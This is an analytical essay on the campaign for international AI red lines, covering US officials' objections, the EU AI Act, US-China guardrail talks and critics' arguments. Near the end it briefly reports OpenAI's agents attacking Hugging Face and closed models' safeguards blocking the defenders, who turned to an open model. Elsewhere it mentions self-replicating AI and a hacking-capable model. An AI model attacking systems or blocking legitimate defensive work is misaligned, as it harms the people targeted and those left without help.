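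The campaign also seems to have missed an earlier target. Its organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the India AI summit in February 2026. India was a difficult host for this, since its representative had told the Security Council five months earlier that countries should avoid stigmatising technologies and must not restrict access to them for development. The campaign's mid-2026 account of its progress lists no such endorsement, which would surely have appeared at the top.

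Guterres had set the same deadline for a narrower goal. In September 2025 he wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 he was still telling the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Far more governments support a ban on those weapons than have asked for red lines on frontier AI. If they couldn't finish that treaty in time, the 15 months the Global Call allowed for agreeing red lines were probably never enough.

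## What have opponents said, and did they answer the precedent argument?

Opponents of international AI limits have mostly not answered the precedent argument. The most important opponent, the US government, rejects international control of AI as a threat to sovereignty and innovation. American officials criticise the EU AI Act for burdening companies, but they have said little or nothing about the practices it bans. Some think tanks come closer to answering the campaign, but they mostly dispute its comparison with arms control.

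### Sovereignty, bureaucracy and innovation

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council debate in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI, according to the UN's transcript. He expected progress to come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations rather than from "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, making it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation.

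Yoshua Bengio had described the red lines campaign to the Council at the same meeting, so Kratsios could have replied to it, but he mentioned neither the campaign nor any existing AI ban. He spoke for less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy.

The precedent argument would not have answered Kratsios's objection. Existing bans show, at most, that governments can agree on limits. He objected to international bodies setting limits at all, and evidence that a treaty is feasible doesn't show that it is legitimate.

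He does share one fear with the campaign. He warned that improper use of AI can reinforce "systems of political control and social engineering", which is roughly the concern UNESCO's members had when they opposed social scoring and mass surveillance. But he thinks regulation makes this danger worse by giving officials more power. Campaigners could reply that a ban on government scoring takes power away from officials, and that Texas, a state generally wary of big government, has such a ban.

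The speech broke sharply with earlier American policy. CSIS points out that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found an international partnership on AI in 2020. In 2025 the United States was the only country to push back against the UN's plans. CSIS traces the change to America's AI Action Plan, in which the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and that China increasingly influences them. The Global Call lists the plan among the texts to build on because it calls for better ways to test AI, even though the administration opposes the global red lines the campaign wants.

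No American officials spoke at an event on red lines that AI Safety Connect held alongside the General Assembly that week, though policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India did, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

Kratsios explained his position more fully in February 2026 at the summit in New Delhi, where the campaign had hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He urged governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

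This is the closest he came to answering the foundation claim. He would presumably put the UNESCO Recommendation in the first category and a binding treaty on red lines in the second, which would leave no international text worth extending. But he named neither, so this is an inference from his general view. Campaigners could reply that every treaty limits a state's freedom, and that governments sign when they get enough in return.

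He also drew a lesson from nuclear power, which he said had promised abundance and then gone unused for decades. The campaign's allies cite nuclear regulation too, as a model for making developers prove that their systems are safe. Strict rules may well have both prevented accidents and held the industry back, so both sides can cite the example. His example challenges the campaign's precedents more seriously than anything American officials have said about AI bans, because it concerns what happened after governments imposed the limits.

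Kratsios supported some regulation, including rules for particular sectors and uses and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. A use ban might fit this approach, but a capability ban would fit badly because it restricts a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States then signed the summit's Delhi Declaration. It had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit in Paris. The administration totally rejects global governance but still signed a general statement about AI, so its signature on such a text is a poor guide to whether it would accept a red line.

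### The EU AI Act as a warning

Campaigners treat the AI Act as a model, but American officials have used it as an example of what other countries should avoid. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), seven weeks before the Global Call's launch, Kratsios told Asian and Pacific governments that they could either follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and be left behind, or make a deal for American technology. He was there to promote American exports, so he had a commercial reason to criticize European regulation.

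Vice President JD Vance had made a similar complaint in Paris in February 2025. He called the EU's technology rules, including the AI Act, onerous, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The Act's bans had begun to apply nine days earlier, but he was objecting to the burden of European regulation in general.

The administration took this view to a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. There it launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. According to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, Kratsios said at the meeting that policymakers should not treat each new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem". Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) observed that American goals largely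 matched those of the biggest AI companies, which want less regulation or a role in writing it.

The principles are not binding, but Forkast reported that the G20 adopted them unanimously, with China and Russia in favour. The G20's members also include the EU, France, Germany and Italy, so the wording was probably mild enough for almost anyone to accept. The vote is still awkward for the campaign, because if UNESCO's 193 members set a precedent by approving a non-binding sentence against social scoring, then the G20 has more recently set one against new AI rules.

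At the same meeting, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave the clearest version of the industry's complaint. He said that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", and that in Europe they are generally illegal. The AI Act bans only a short list of practices, so his criticism describes it poorly. The criticism better fits the proposal from the campaign's allies that developers prove a model is safe before releasing it, because every new frontier model would then start out illegal.

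European officials defended their rules in general but not the bans specifically. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the two sides were reaching similar results, with Europe regulating in advance and the United States often acting through the courts. By then, the Trump administration had set up a voluntary pre-release review of some advanced models, which can give officials access for up to 30 days (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)). In April, another commissioner, Magnus Brunner, had rejected the charge that European regulation stifles innovation (Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026)). Neither commissioner appears to have cited the ban on social scoring as a success for others to copy.

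Critics can also point out that Europe has partly accepted their complaint. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a "deregulatory turn" in the EU, which officials presented as necessary to keep up with American and Chinese companies. But the July 2026 amendment added to the AI Act's bans while loosening other parts of it, so campaigners could fairly reply that Europe has so far reconsidered the Act's paperwork but not its bans.

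### Has Vance supported binding guardrails?

The FAQ on the French version of the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for "binding international guardrails on AI" since the launch. It gives no source, and the claim appears to be wrong.

The closest match is a sentence from his Paris speech, in which he asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it (Tri States Public Radio (2025)). The Washington Times (2025) presented the remark as inviting Europe to start again with a lighter approach. He did not mention binding rules in that sentence, which came seven months before the campaign began. His government then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

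Vance's statements in September 2026 point the other way. On the All-In podcast, he mocked AI developers who say they have built Frankenstein and then propose "a one-world governance structure" as the solution (Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026)). He said that if they are building Frankenstein, they should stop. He also called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026)). He did want Congress and the White House to agree on rules, but American ones that would keep the country ahead of China (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)).

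The organisers could not have known about these remarks when they wrote the mid-2026 version of the FAQ. But they had no good evidence for the claim at the time, and it misleads readers about one of the campaign's main obstacles.

Vance also argues from precedent. After a White House meeting with technology executives, he said that competition and existing product liability law could make AI safer, and that the government should "try what has worked in the past" before building anything larger. He accepted that careful regulation can improve safety (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026)). Liability has a long record with cars and medicines, so it is a much better tested precedent than the EU's bans. But courts award damages after the harm. The campaign wants red lines mainly for harms that might be irreversible, and a company can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that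 also destroys the company and the courts.

### The talks with China

The Trump administration began discussing guardrails with China while publicly rejecting global governance. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a best-practices protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

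Accounts differ on what the United States and China agreed. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported an agreement to establish shared guardrails. Two weeks later Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, described only an agreement to keep discussing whether to set them, and added that the United States wanted to maintain its advantage (Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*). Hegseth's more modest account fits better with what followed.

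In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). That week, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw a gap between the administration's public statements and its private diplomacy.

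The two positions can be reconciled, because Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, and a deal between two governments puts no institution above either of them. Even Republicans who distrust the UN may accept such a deal. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma supported the talks because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on AI's parameters, according to Semafor. This suggests that the United States might agree to a red line with China even if it would refuse the same one from the UN General Assembly.

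Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account again stressed human control. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which covered a single decision.

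Press accounts of the 2026 talks give no sign that either side cited the 2024 statement, although Xi had agreed to it himself.

Outside analysts have been quicker to use this precedent. *Before parity*, in China Books Review, proposes extending the principle behind the nuclear weapons agreement to biological threats that AI makes worse. This is the most convincing form of the foundation claim, because the parties are the same and the new rule would resemble the old one. Neither government seems to have taken up the proposal.

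Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests instead that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, shocked both governments into resuming talks on a subject they had last discussed formally in Geneva in May 2024. It draws parallels with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped lead to limits on nuclear testing and proliferation, and Chernobyl, which led to international reporting of nuclear accidents. Bessent's proposal closely resembles the response to Chernobyl. It would require governments to report incidents but would not prohibit anything, so existing AI bans would have been little help in arguing for it.

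### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a capability ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

It is unclear whether either sponsor has cited an existing AI ban. According to Newsweek, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, an argument from urgency that needs no precedent. The EU's bans would not have helped him much, because none covers superintelligence and the vice president was already using the AI Act as an example of bad law.

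### Objections from critics outside government

Some people who worry about AI as much as the campaigners do think the campaign's red lines are too vague. In an online exchange with the organisers, one critic argued that a red line should be a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when someone crosses it, and the website's examples looked to him like ordinary targets for regulation. He invented some bad red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs, and said he could not see how they differed from the campaign's.

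He added that people already use AI for mass surveillance. This may be the closest any critic has come to disputing one of the AI precedents, since the campaign cites the UNESCO Recommendation, which opposes this use.

An organiser conceded that limits on AI behaviour have a grey area, but replied that regulators often have to set a threshold where no natural one exists. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, he said, it might be a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He argued that the figure could have been ten times higher or lower, and that what matters is having a line. He wanted a technical body to define each red line precisely and update the definition as the science changes. In principle, this is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, but it doesn't answer the point about surveillance.

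The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that works on nuclear deterrence, is mainly concerned with verification. It considers treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap to be a category error. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection weakens the campaign's analogy with weapons treaties. It does not affect the EU's bans, which never depended on counting anything, although the EU also never had to convince a suspicious rival that it was complying.

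The campaign's reply is to plan for verification from the start. The FAQ proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would develop standard audits and check compliance independently, while national governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. Bengio told the Security Council that agreements would need new verification technology because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on software and hardware for this. The IDAIS scientists would accept evidence from developers ranging from rigorous tests to mathematical proofs. For now these are mostly proposals. But some of the inputs the think tank lists are physical and fairly easy to count, so its objection applies less to an agreement that limits chips or data centres than to one that limits what models can do.

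The same institute argues that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it catches up. Bessent made a similar point in May, saying that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also advises against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation over limits on AI models. It responds to Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would constrain China and impose "modest constraints" on the United States.

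The campaign's general answer is that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* offers a more practical answer, citing the Cold War rather than an AI ban as precedent. The United States would let China buy computer chips on equal terms if China agreed to ban recursive self-improvement. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, so China would at least be interested. LawAI expects strong resistance in the United States, because Chinese AI might catch up or take the lead.

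Others fear that safety rules would entrench the countries and companies that already lead in AI. Pakistan's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the team, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

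The organisers reply that red lines would prevent severe risks while allowing safe innovation. Whether that is true depends on the red line. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would cost an honest start-up almost nothing, but requiring companies to prove that a model can't help a hacker could ruin a small company and might also weaken the tools that defenders need.

The objection most relevant to the AI Act is that regional law is a poor guide to global agreement. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* starts from the premise that international cooperation takes considerable effort and resources, and that many AI issues don't need it. It gives four reasons for states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to escape regulation, countries that lack the capacity to regulate alone, and the need for compatible rules.

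Social scoring does poorly on the first of these criteria, because a city that scores its residents harms mainly those residents. The EU's ban is therefore weak evidence of how states behave when they need each other's consent. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves across the internet would be a much better candidate for international cooperation.

Campaigners already use part of this reasoning in the FAQ, where they argue that a treaty would stop companies from moving to less strict countries. That argument doesn't depend on Europe's ban on social scoring. But while competition between countries makes a common rule useful, it also gives each government a reason to stay out of the treaty.
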